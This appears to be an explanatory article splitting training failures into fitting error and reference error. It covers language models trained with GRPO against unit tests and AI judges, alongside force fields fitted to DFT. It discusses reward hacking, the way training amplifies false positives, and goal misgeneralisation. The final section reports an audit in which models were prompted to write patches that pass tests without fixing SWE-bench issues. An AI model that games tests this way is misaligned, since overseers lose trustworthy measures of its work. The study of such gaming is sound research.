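# Fitting error and reference error when AI models are trained against unit tests and AI judges

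## Policies, graders and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning against an automatic grader is a way to train AI models, mainly large language models that write code, solve mathematics problems and answer questions. The model attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the results, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. A long training run needs millions of scores, so much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to read the individual attempts.

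Training a model against unit tests or an AI judge can go wrong in two ways. The model may fail to do what the grader rewards (*fitting error*), or the grader may reward something other than what its designers want (*reference error*). More training directly addresses only fitting error, and it can increase reference error. Neither term is standard in machine learning, where researchers mostly write about reward hacking, reward gaming, specification gaming or reward overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these as synonyms or close relatives. These terms describe the resulting behaviour, so discussing the size of each error requires separate terms. Similar errors occur in molecular simulation. Chemists fit a machine-learned force field, a fast model of the forces on atoms, to results from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate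 quantum-mechanical method. The force field can match DFT closely and still inherit DFT's errors against experiment.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, because it can be seen as a rule for producing outputs from prompts. The rule is probabilistic, so a language model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different answers. Training changes the probability of each possible answer.

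A round of training starts with a prompt, say a programming problem. The policy writes a group of n answers, and the grader gives each one a reward, r₁ to rₙ. The algorithm then needs some standard for telling a good reward from a bad one, since a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Older algorithms rely on a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced that network with something much cheaper, the average reward of the group, and named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each answer receives an *advantage*, which is its reward measured against its own group:

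Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, the algorithm clips the size of each change and adds a penalty for moving far from an earlier copy of the policy.

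Suppose the policy writes sixteen programs and four pass their tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one of the sixteen passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all sixteen pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Because the advantage depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods use, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

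DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO on about 5.3 million graded answers, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The formula for the advantage doesn't account for whether an answer is right, so a wrong program that happens to pass gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. Such a program is a *false positive*, a wrong output that the grader accepts. A *false negative* is a right output that the grader rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

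### Tests, judges, rubrics and reward models

A *grader* is whatever assigns the reward in training; many papers call it a "verifier". For competition programming problems, DeepSeek compiled R1-Zero's code and ran it against predefined test cases. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between designated tags. This format check is part of the grader too, although it has nothing to do with whether the program works.

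Unit tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. If the task is to write a sorting function and the only test checks that the list 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3, a function that sorts will pass, but so will one that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input.

Many tasks have no such test. Nobody can write a small program that decides whether an explanation of a diagnosis is clear, so designers give the output to an AI judge, often with a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains a template for generating rubrics automatically. The judge sees the question, the response and a single criterion, and answers yes, part or no. The weighted answers add up to the reward. For example, if the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the verdicts are yes, no and yes, the response earns 7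 points out of 10. The template also calls for criteria that still separate responses when all of them are broadly acceptable. This matters for GRPO because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the baseline judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answers yes or no for each criterion.

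An older kind of grader is the *learned reward model*. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and engineers train a network to predict those preferences. The network outputs a single number, which becomes the reward. Training the reward model adds another source of error, because its predictions can fail to match the human labels it learned from. This error is separate from how well the policy does under the reward model and from whether the labels capture what the designers want. Test suites don't have this extra error because nobody fits them to labelled examples. Judges that work from a prompt alone don't have it either, because they haven't been trained on labels for the grading task.

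The labels can also come from a model. For the helpfulness part of R1's training, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. A reward model trained on such data approximates another model's approximation of human taste. For mathematics and code, the team avoided learned reward models because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

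By 2026 the company had changed its practice again. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check and a judge guided by rubrics for the rest, and it has dropped reward models that output only a number. The same network serves as policy and judge, and DeepSeek trains its judging with reinforcement learning too. This brings back, in another form, the fitting to labels that a prompted judge avoids. For the policy, any such error is part of the grader. If a reward model or a trained judge fails to match its own labels, and so gives a verdict the designers would not have given, that counts as reference error for the policy training against it.

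### Defining the two errors

Let x stand for a task, y for an output, and let the grader's score g(x, y) and the intended score t(x, y) both run from 0 to 1. Averaging over the tasks and over the outputs that a policy π produces gives two numbers:

- G(π), the average score that the grader gives the policy's outputs;
- T(π), the average score those outputs would get if every verdict were the one the designers want.

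The intended score depends on what the designers care about. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designers care about valid reasoning, but a success if they care only about answers. The same policy and grader can therefore have a small reference error for one team and a large one for another.

*Fitting error* is the best average score that any policy could get from the grader, minus G(π). For pass/fail grading it is at most 1 − G(π), and equals 1 − G(π) if some policy could pass everything. A little of it may be deliberate, because the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy can stop the policy short of the maximum. *Reference error* is the mismatch between the grader's verdicts and the intended ones, measured on a specified set of outputs. A test suite's reference error can therefore differ for each collection of programs run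 through it. On the policy's own outputs, reference error is G(π) − T(π), which is Wang and colleagues' "proxy gap" with the sign reversed and averaged over what the policy writes.

Now let π∗ be the ideal policy, the one with the highest intended score. What the designers lose by having π instead is T(π∗) − T(π). Subtracting G(π∗) and adding it back, and doing the same with G(π), changes nothing and splits the loss into three parts:

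T(π∗) − T(π) = [T(π∗) − G(π∗)] + [G(π∗) − G(π)] + [G(π) − T(π)]

The bracket T(π∗) − G(π∗) is the grader's error on ideal behaviour. If the ideal policy gets everything right, this is the share of its outputs that the grader wrongly rejects, which can be large. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. If an ideal policy wrote its answers in those forms, the checker would wrongly reject about 5% to 46% of them, depending on the configuration.

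The bracketed term G(π∗) − G(π) is the difference between the two policies' scores under the grader. It is at most the fitting error, because the ideal policy cannot score above the grader's maximum. It can also be negative, because π may outscore the ideal policy if it has found false positives or has learned to write every answer in the only format a strict checker accepts.

That leaves G(π) − T(π), the reference error on the policy's own outputs. When grading is pass/fail, right outputs that pass count equally in G and T, so the difference is the share of outputs that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives, and the two kinds of error can cancel. If the grader accepts 10 wrong outputs in a hundred and rejects 10 right ones, G equals T even though one verdict in five is mistaken. Training will still reinforce the 10 wrong outputs and push down the 10 right ones, so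 a report of reference error needs to give both the false-positive and false-negative shares.

Many papers give rates instead of shares: the false-positive rate is the fraction of *wrong* outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of *right* outputs that it rejects. The two forms are linked by

G(π) − T(π) = (false-positive rate) × (1 − T(π)) − (false-negative rate) × T(π)

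so even with both rates fixed, reference error changes as the policy gets more answers right.

The split holds for partial scores as well as for pass/fail, provided T and G use the same scale. Wang and colleagues describe the output of learned reward models as a single uncalibrated number, so these models don't meet that condition. A score of 4.2 from such a model has no natural equivalent on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting T from G means little until somebody calibrates one against the other.

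### An example with 100 tasks

In this example, a policy submits one program for each of 100 solvable programming tasks. The test suites are incomplete but never reject a correct program. The ideal policy solves and passes all 100 tasks, so the grader makes no error on ideal behaviour and the best possible score is 100. Policy A passes 60 tasks, and 57 of those programs are correct. Policy B passes 90, of which 54 are correct.

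| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed under the grader | 60 | 90 |
| Fitting error | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong programs that pass (reference error) | 3 | 36 |
| Right programs (true success) | 57 | 54 |
| Loss against the ideal policy | 43 | 46 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 3 of 43 (7%) | 36 of 46 (78%) |

If further training turned A into B, the training log shows a jump from 60 to 90, but the designers have three fewer working programs because fitting error fell by 30 points while reference error rose by 33.

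I suspect the last row will surprise readers who think of accuracy as a property of the test suite. The suites are the same for both policies, but their false-positive rate rises from 7% on A's outputs to 78% on B's because B submits different wrong programs, ones that these tests happen to miss. An audit of A's outputs would have shown a rather good grader and given no warning about B. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

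Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the same situation in general form in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They also assume a grader that never rejects a correct response, so the average reward is the share of responses that are correct plus the share that are incorrect but accepted. True success falls whenever the loss from a smaller proportion of accepted responses being correct outweighs the gain from accepting more responses. In the example, 30 more passes at A's rate of 95% correct would have added 28.5 correct programs. But the rate fell to 60%, which across 90 passes meant 31.5 fewer correct programs, for a net loss of three. Moya and colleagues also found this pattern in actual training, where a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

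They also prove that, without outside information about correctness, the complete record of a training run (prompts, responses, rewards, gradients) looks the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or some are wrong. T(π), unlike G(π), therefore can't be read from the log. Estimating it requires a *second reference*, a stronger or independent check used to measure the grader and never to give reward.

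Reference error can rise without the policy getting worse. If B had passed 90 tasks and solved 80 of them correctly, reference error would still have risen from 3 points to 10, but the designers would have gained 23 working programs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts grader errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by how they affect the speed at which the true reward grows in training. Common measures of grader quality, such as how often a grader ranks two outputs correctly, treat every deviation as harmful. Reference error as defined here has a similar limitation. It measures the size of the mismatch, and T(π) is needed to tell how much harm the mismatch did.

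*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of an imperfect grader another way, by comparing the true reward of two policies, one trained optimally on the true reward and one trained optimally on the imperfect substitute. Since each policy is optimal for its own target, none of the difference comes from poor optimisation. This simplifies the theory, but a team with one half-trained policy and no access to the true reward cannot observe the true reward of either optimal policy.

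### Older distinctions

The idea that a system can fail to meet its target, and that the target itself can differ from what the designer wants, is much older than GRPO. In 2018 Ortega and Maini distinguished three specifications of an AI system. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug reasonably quickly without breaking anything. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does once deployed.

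Reference error corresponds loosely to the gap between the ideal and the design, and fitting error to the gap between the design and the behaviour. One reason the match is inexact is that *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification along with the reward, so the ideal and the design can differ even when the grader is faultless. Another is that the revealed specification concerns behaviour in deployment, while fitting error is measured on whatever tasks the grader marks.

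The same paper also discusses the "define-optimize" decomposition, which is closer to the split between fitting and reference error. In it, one first specifies an objective that captures what people want, then optimises for it. Failures at defining correspond to reference error and failures at optimising to fitting error. However, the reference error that matters depends on which outputs the policy produces, and those change during optimisation. Define-optimize differs in suggesting that one can finish the objective before optimising.

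Readers from AI safety will think of *outer* and *inner alignment*, terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal, which is close to removing reference error. Inner alignment, unlike fitting error, concerns a trained model that itself searches for outputs according to some internal objective, and the risk that this objective differs from the training objective.

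Their toy example shows the difference. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors are red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Both habits earn full reward in training, so fitting error is zero either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second habit fails. Conversely, a policy that cannot solve hard programming problems has a large fitting error even if it has no internal objective. DeepMind (2022) uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, and notes that this can happen even when the specification is correct. Both errors can therefore be zero on the training tasks whether or not the agent would go to a blue door. Measuring fitting error on the new mazes would reveal the failure, because the original reward is still given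 only for reaching doors.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that a product complies with each of its written requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Fitting error resembles a failure of verification. Validation checks the product against what its users need, so it corresponds to measuring T(π) itself. When a product passes verification but fails validation, engineers look for wrong or incomplete requirements, which correspond to reference error. The terms can be confusing because the "verifier" in machine-learning papers serves as both the requirements and the inspection. Unlike an engineer who finds a gap in the requirements, a policy in training can't ask what the customer meant, because it receives only the score.

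## Force fields that match quantum calculations and miss experiment

Like a policy in training, a machine-learned force field learns only from the numbers its reference method produces. But chemists can also check that method against laboratory measurements, so for some systems they know the size of both the fitting error and the reference error.

A *force field* is a function that takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom. A simulation uses the forces to move the atoms forward by a tiny time step, often half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), then recalculates the forces, and repeats this millions of times. Chemists use the recorded motion to calculate properties such as a liquid's density or a crystal's melting point. When a force field is fitted to DFT results, fitting error is the difference between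 its results and DFT's, and reference error is the difference between DFT's results and experiment.

### Why DFT is approximate

The forces between atoms depend on their electrons, and solving the quantum mechanics of many interacting electrons exactly takes too much computation for all but the smallest systems. DFT simplifies the problem by working with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. The density determines the energy exactly in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one part of that energy, the *exchange-correlation* energy, which accounts for the ways electrons avoid one another. Chemists replace this part with an approximation called a *functional*, and have many to choose from.

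The widely used PBE functional estimates the exchange-correlation energy from the electron density at each point and how steeply it changes there. SCAN, a newer functional, also uses the electrons' kinetic energy, and its designers built it to obey known mathematical properties of the exact functional. The choice matters a great deal for water. Ice floats with SCAN, but PBE makes it denser than liquid water, as Piaggi, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Phase Equilibrium of Water with Hexagonal and Cubic Ice*.

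### Fitting a network to DFT

A direct DFT simulation can handle a few hundred atoms for some tens of picoseconds, too short to watch water freeze. A machine-learned force field replaces the DFT calculation at each step with a much faster prediction. *Machine learning force fields* (Botu, Batra and colleagues, 2016) describes how to build one for aluminium: generate varied arrangements of atoms, calculate the forces on them quantum-mechanically, encode each atom's surroundings as a list of numbers, select a representative training set and train a model to turn the numbers into forces. Many other models predict the energy and obtain the forces from its slope. They usually treat the total energy as a sum of contributions from single atoms, each depending only on neighbours within a few ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

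The training set has to cover whatever the simulation will encounter. For a model of ice forming on feldspar, a common mineral, Piaggi, Selloni and colleagues (2023), in *A First-Principles Machine-Learning Force Field for Heterogeneous Ice Nucleation on Microcline Feldspar*, started with a small set and trained a first network. They ran simulations with it, picked out configurations where its force errors were high, calculated SCAN energies and forces for those, and trained again. After several rounds they had 11,172 configurations. They measured the energy error as

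ε = √⟨((E_network − E_DFT) / N)²⟩

where N is the number of atoms and the angle brackets mean an average over configurations. The result was 0.81 meV per atom. A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV. No experimental quantity appears in the formula, so even an error of zero would leave SCAN's own mistakes in place.

### Ice that melts at 312 K

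The 2021 water simulations used a network trained on SCAN calculations for liquid water and 15 forms of ice. To test it, Piaggi and colleagues simulated freezing, extracted configurations along the way and recalculated their energies with SCAN. The network matched SCAN very closely, with energies typically deviating by 1.1 meV per molecule for ordinary hexagonal ice and 1.3 meV for the rarer cubic ice. But its hexagonal ice melted at 312 K (39 °C), while real ice melts at 273.15 K (0 °C). A separate simulation with ice and water side by side confirmed the network's melting point, with the crystal growing at 310 K and melting at 312.5 K.

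Either the network or SCAN could have caused the 39 K gap. Simulating melting with SCAN directly would have settled the question, but at far too high a cost. Instead, the team *reweighted* the network's simulation. A simulation visits low-energy configurations more often than high-energy ones, in proportions that depend on the energies it uses. If SCAN assigns a configuration a higher energy than the network does, a SCAN simulation would have visited it less often, so it should count for less in the average. In the simplest case, at a single temperature T, each configuration gets the weight

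w = exp(−(E_SCAN − E_network) / kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The SCAN average of any property O is then the network's average of O × w divided by its average of w. At 300 K, a configuration whose total energy is 26 meV higher under SCAN than under the network counts about 37% as much as one on which they agree. Only the selected configurations need a SCAN calculation, and nobody has to run the dynamics again.

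The reweighted melting point was 308 K, which splits the gap in two:

312 − 273 = (312 − 308) + (308 − 273), or 39 K = 4 K + 35 K

Fitting error accounts for at most about 4 K, and part of that arose because the team used a more precise numerical setting for the new SCAN calculations than for the training data. The other 35 K is the difference between SCAN and experiment, so further training on the same data could not have removed it.

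Reweighting works only if the network already samples the configurations that matter under SCAN. With SCAN weights, the effective sample shrank from about 5% of the configurations to 0.1%. This was still enough to determine the melting point to within about 2 K, but the method would have failed with a poorer network.

Melting points are sensitive to small energy errors because ice and water are close in free energy near melting. In this model, melting takes 7.6 kJ/mol at 312 K, so the two phases differ in entropy by about 24 J/mol per kelvin. An error of only about 100 J/mol, or 1 meV per molecule, in favour of one phase is enough to shift the melting point by 4 K. The 35 K gap corresponds to roughly 9 meV per molecule. An error that consistently favours ice does not average out over a simulation as random errors largely do.

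Other properties from the same simulations show how differently the two errors can combine:

| Property | Network | SCAN (reweighted) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of ordinary ice (K) | 312 | 308 | 273 |
| Heat of fusion (kJ/mol) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Temperature of maximum liquid density (K) | 333 | 321 | 277 |
| Liquid density at the melting point (g/cm³) | 1.002 | 1.020 | 0.999 |

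The network's liquid density is within 0.3% of experiment, but only because two errors cancel. SCAN's density is about 2% too high, and the network's is about 2% below SCAN's. Someone who compared the network only with experiment would have judged density its greatest success.

A second way to locate an error is to build the force field again. The feldspar network was trained on SCAN calculations, like the earlier one, but also had to cover potassium, aluminium and silicon. It gave a melting point of 307 K for ice. Piaggi and colleagues attribute the excess above experiment to SCAN making the hydrogen bonds between water molecules too strong.

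A similar comparison can be made for r2SCAN, a revised version of SCAN. *Why ice is so slippery* (Bore, Persson and Sveinsson, 2026) simulates glass sliding on ice using a "density-corrected" form of r2SCAN, which applies the functional to a better electron density. Its force field gives liquid water a density of 0.948 g/cm³ at 300 K. An earlier force field, with a different network design and different training configurations, gave 0.950. The two agree within about 0.2%, and both are about 5% below the experimental 0.996. The error therefore probably comes from the functional, or something else both simulations share, rather than from a fault in either network.

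The same model melts ice at 289 K, 16 K too high. Bore and colleagues therefore measure every temperature relative to the model's own melting point. On that scale, the model's friction stresses agree closely with those from TIP4P/Ice, a conventional water model tuned to experiments. So a known reference error can be harmless for one question even when it is large for another.

### Classical nuclei and uncertain measurements

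The difference between a DFT-based simulation and experiment isn't always due to the functional alone. The melting simulations above treat atomic nuclei as classical particles, although hydrogen is light enough for quantum effects to matter. In 2021 this was a plausible explanation for part of SCAN's 35 K gap, because an earlier calculation with another functional had found that treating nuclei quantum mechanically lowered the melting point by 8 K.

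In *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) included the quantum motion of nuclei by the standard method of representing each nucleus as a ring of linked copies. With a SCAN-based network, this raised the melting point from 311 K to 330 K. The melting point rose with all four functionals they tried, whereas measurements on water with heavier hydrogen imply that quantum effects lower the real melting point by more than 4 K. Treating nuclei classically had offset some of SCAN's error, so the more realistic simulation widened the gap from the measured melting point to 57 K.

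Experiments can also disagree with each other. Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, trained networks for eight metals on PBE and on r2SCAN. Each functional's bias carried over to its networks, with r2SCAN giving denser liquids and higher melting points than PBE. The density errors in the simulated liquids also correlated with DFT's own errors for the solid metals, which is good evidence that the networks inherited their errors from DFT. But published measurements of liquid density and diffusion vary widely. For diffusion in liquid copper, the PBE and r2SCAN networks each matched a different set of experiments, so judging which functional was more accurate required deciding which experiments to trust.

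### When the network is the larger problem

A force field can have a low average error and still fit poorly where accuracy matters most. An early machine-learned force field for aluminium had an average force error of only about 0.03 eV per ångström. *A learning scheme to predict atomic forces and accelerate materials simulations* (2015) reports that its results for the crystal's vibrations and heat capacity were nearly indistinguishable from those of DFT. Atoms in solid aluminium move mainly by hopping into a *vacancy*, an empty site in the crystal. In the vacancy simulations, however, the energy barrier to a hop was 0.49 eV, compared with 0.59 eV from DFT.

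One hopping atom contributes little to an average over a whole crystal. It travels about 1.4 ångströms from its site to the top of the barrier, and a consistent force error of 0.07 eV per ångström over that distance can lower the barrier by 0.1 eV. Hopping rates depend exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature that error makes hops almost 50 times too frequent.

This is still fitting error, and better training data can reduce it. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (2019) describes a force field trained during a simulation of a 31-atom aluminium crystal with a vacancy. Its predictions along the hopping path closely match the DFT barrier.

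For some properties, differences between network designs can exceed differences between functionals. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Exchange-Correlation Functionals and Neural Network Architectures on Li+-Ion Conductivity*, trained three network designs on two functionals to simulate lithium moving through a solid battery electrolyte. At 700 K, switching functionals changed the diffusion coefficient by 25% to 50%, while the spread between network designs was 60% to 80%. One network trained on PBE gave the same value as another trained on the more computationally demanding HSE functional, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that the functional made no difference.

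The 2026 study of quantum nuclei compares four published force fields for water. All were fitted to a functional called revPBE0-D3, but their liquid densities at melting range from 0.895 to 1.073 g/cm³. Li, Yang and colleagues traced the disagreement between two of them to the training data, since one training set contained no ice. When they trained the same kind of network on their own data, the discrepancy disappeared. Another of the four gave 1.00 g/cm³, almost exactly the experimental value, although a direct DFT simulation with that functional gave 0.92, so it came close to experiment while reproducing its reference poorly, as the SCAN network did for density.

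### UniFFBench and the "reality gap"

Universal force fields cover most of the periodic table with a single model, and their developers mostly test them against more DFT calculations. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with experimental data on about 1,500 minerals. Two models, Orb and MatterSim, completed every simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed in more than 85% of cases. The four most stable models had average density errors of up to about 10%, while practical use requires errors of 2% to 3%. The models score well on computational benchmarks but agree poorly with experiment, a contrast that Mannan and colleagues call a "reality gap".

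The headline comparison sets the force fields directly against experiment, so it doesn't separate fitting error from DFT error. Only a check on ten minerals also includes DFT values. In that check, the average density error was 5.2% for the force fields and 2.5% for DFT, so DFT error alone cannot explain the force fields' disagreement with experiment. The difference between the two averages is not the fitting error, though, because errors in opposite directions can cancel for individual minerals.

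Stiffness gives clearer examples. The shear modulus measures how strongly a material resists a change of shape. For calcite, experiment gives 37.8 GPa and DFT 37.0, but four of the five force fields in the comparison give between 88 and 109, so almost all of their error comes from the force fields themselves. For cobalt, DFT has the larger error, giving 127 GPa against a measured 84, while the force field MatterSim gives 82. A force field can match energies and forces well and still get stiffness wrong, because stiffness depends on how the forces change as the material deforms, which the usual training constrains only indirectly. Mannan and colleagues leave a systematic measurement of DFT's error against experiment to future work.

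### How chemists lower reference error

The most direct remedy is to choose a better functional, redo the training calculations and refit the force field. Moving from PBE to SCAN makes simulated ice float. Density-corrected r2SCAN then reduces the error in the melting point from 35 K to 16 K with classical nuclei. But a functional that improves one property can worsen another. revPBE0-D3 adds to revPBE-D3 a share of *exact exchange*, a way of calculating part of the exchange-correlation energy that takes more computation. In the simulations with quantum nuclei, this lowered the melting point from 313 K to 303 K, closer to experiment, but increased the error in liquid density from 8% to 10%. For the liquid metals, neither PBE nor r2SCAN was consistently more accurate in density or diffusion.

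Chemists can also refit the force field to experiment. After training it on quantum calculations, they use it to simulate something measurable, such as an infrared spectrum, and adjust it until the simulated spectrum matches the measured one. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, note that such models predict the chosen measurements better than the original quantum method. But suitable experiments are often unavailable, and experiments have errors of their own. A model that matches the fitted properties can also be wrong about others. TIP4P/Ice, the water model tuned to experiments, melts at 270 K, only 3 K too low, but its heat of fusion is about 10% too small.

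Dral and colleagues propose a third approach: learn how quantum methods relate to one another, then use the pattern to predict the results of a more accurate method that is not in the training data. They first demonstrated this on ammonia, a molecule that can turn inside out like an umbrella. They trained one network on energies from several methods of increasing accuracy, up to a computationally demanding one called CCSD(T). The calculations used two *basis sets*, which are sets of mathematical functions for describing the electrons. Larger basis sets are more accurate but take more computation.

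An input to the network specifies the method, so after training it can estimate the energy under any of them. The team then combined these estimates with an established formula:

E = E_cheap(extrapolated to an infinite basis set) + [E_CCSD(T) − E_cheap](smaller basis set)

The formula uses MP2, the faster method, to estimate how the energy changes as the basis set grows, and the bracketed term corrects for MP2 being less accurate than CCSD(T). No training example contained the combined energy. On configurations held out from training, the average error against a more accurate theoretical estimate was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best of the training methods calculated directly (1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV per molecule). Applying the formula to energies from the quantum calculations themselves gave an error of 0.010, so imperfect fitting removed only a small part of the improvement.

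The second demonstration uses malonaldehyde, a molecule in which a hydrogen atom can pass from one oxygen atom to another. The training data came from three DFT functionals that differ only in their share of exact exchange, which was 0%, 25% or 100%. The network takes the share as an input and can estimate energies for values in between. Dral and colleagues chose the share using only two CCSD(T) energies, one for the stable structure and one for the top of the barrier. The network matched the barrier height from those energies when the share was 45.5%. After the team let both structures relax, the barrier error was 0.05 kcal/mol, compared with 1.23 kcal/mol for the best training functional.

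The setting was chosen to match that barrier, so errors along the rest of the hydrogen's path are a harder test. These averaged 0.14 kcal/mol, against 0.46 to 0.84 for the training functionals. The simulation matched experiment less closely. Quantum tunnelling of the hydrogen splits an energy level, and the simulation gave a splitting of 29.8 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy), against a measured 21.6. Approximations in the tunnelling calculation may contribute to the gap, since a force field trained up to CCSD(T) with a larger basis set also gave too high a value, 25.3, with the same tunnelling theory.

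Each network covered a single small molecule, with training configurations spaced closely enough to resolve tiny differences between methods. Universal force fields have far fewer configurations per compound, and it is not yet known whether they can learn the relationships between methods well enough to become more accurate than their training data.

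## Unit tests as the grader: what they check and what they miss

Researchers have compared the results of unit tests with stronger checks and found that the tests pass some incorrect code and fail some correct code. The size of these errors depends heavily on which model wrote the code.

### The case for tests

Tests have an advantage over any grader that only reads code because they run the program. The verdict depends on what the program does, so a confident comment or a tidy layout can't change it. In a stable environment the same program gets the same verdict every time, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the test. Tests also take few resources to run.

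Some researchers go further and consider such rewards hard or impossible to game, and Gupta and Joshi give two examples. Srivastava and Aggarwal, in a 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argue that automatic checks almost eliminate reward hacking because a model cannot fool a compiler or a proof checker. Cui and colleagues, who developed a training method called PRIME, call an exact match with a reference answer unhackable.

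The argument about compilers is correct but narrow, because somebody still has to choose the inputs and the expected results. And because the tests are repeatable, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, which makes it easy for training to reinforce. A false positive that the policy can learn to produce reliably is an *exploitable error*.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, then grade the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and is there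 to catch patches that break something else. SWE-bench Verified is for evaluation, but several public training sets grade patches in much the same way.

The benchmark also received more human checking than most training sets. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, partly because every task comes from a change the project's maintainers accepted.

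### Inputs the tests omit

Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, but "correct" only if it meets the requirement. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to coding agents. The difference can be large even for short exercises. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates on HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

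*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often a model succeeds when it tries to find such gaps. The audit covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, Astropy and Django. For each task, an attacking model saw the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the *reference fix*, the patch the developers had accepted. It was asked to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

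Rajan first discarded passing patches that matched the reference fix apart from trivial differences. For the rest, another model wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both the patch and the reference fix. A task counts as *hackable* if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference fix on at least one input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches passed on 14 tasks, but the comparison showed that on three of them the attacker had only reproduced the real fix, leaving 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. The tests had not changed, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

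| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a correct patch can behave differently from the reference fix, for example on an input the issue doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which had code that differed from the developers' version. A person read the passing patches by Sonnet 4 and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), but nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference fix.

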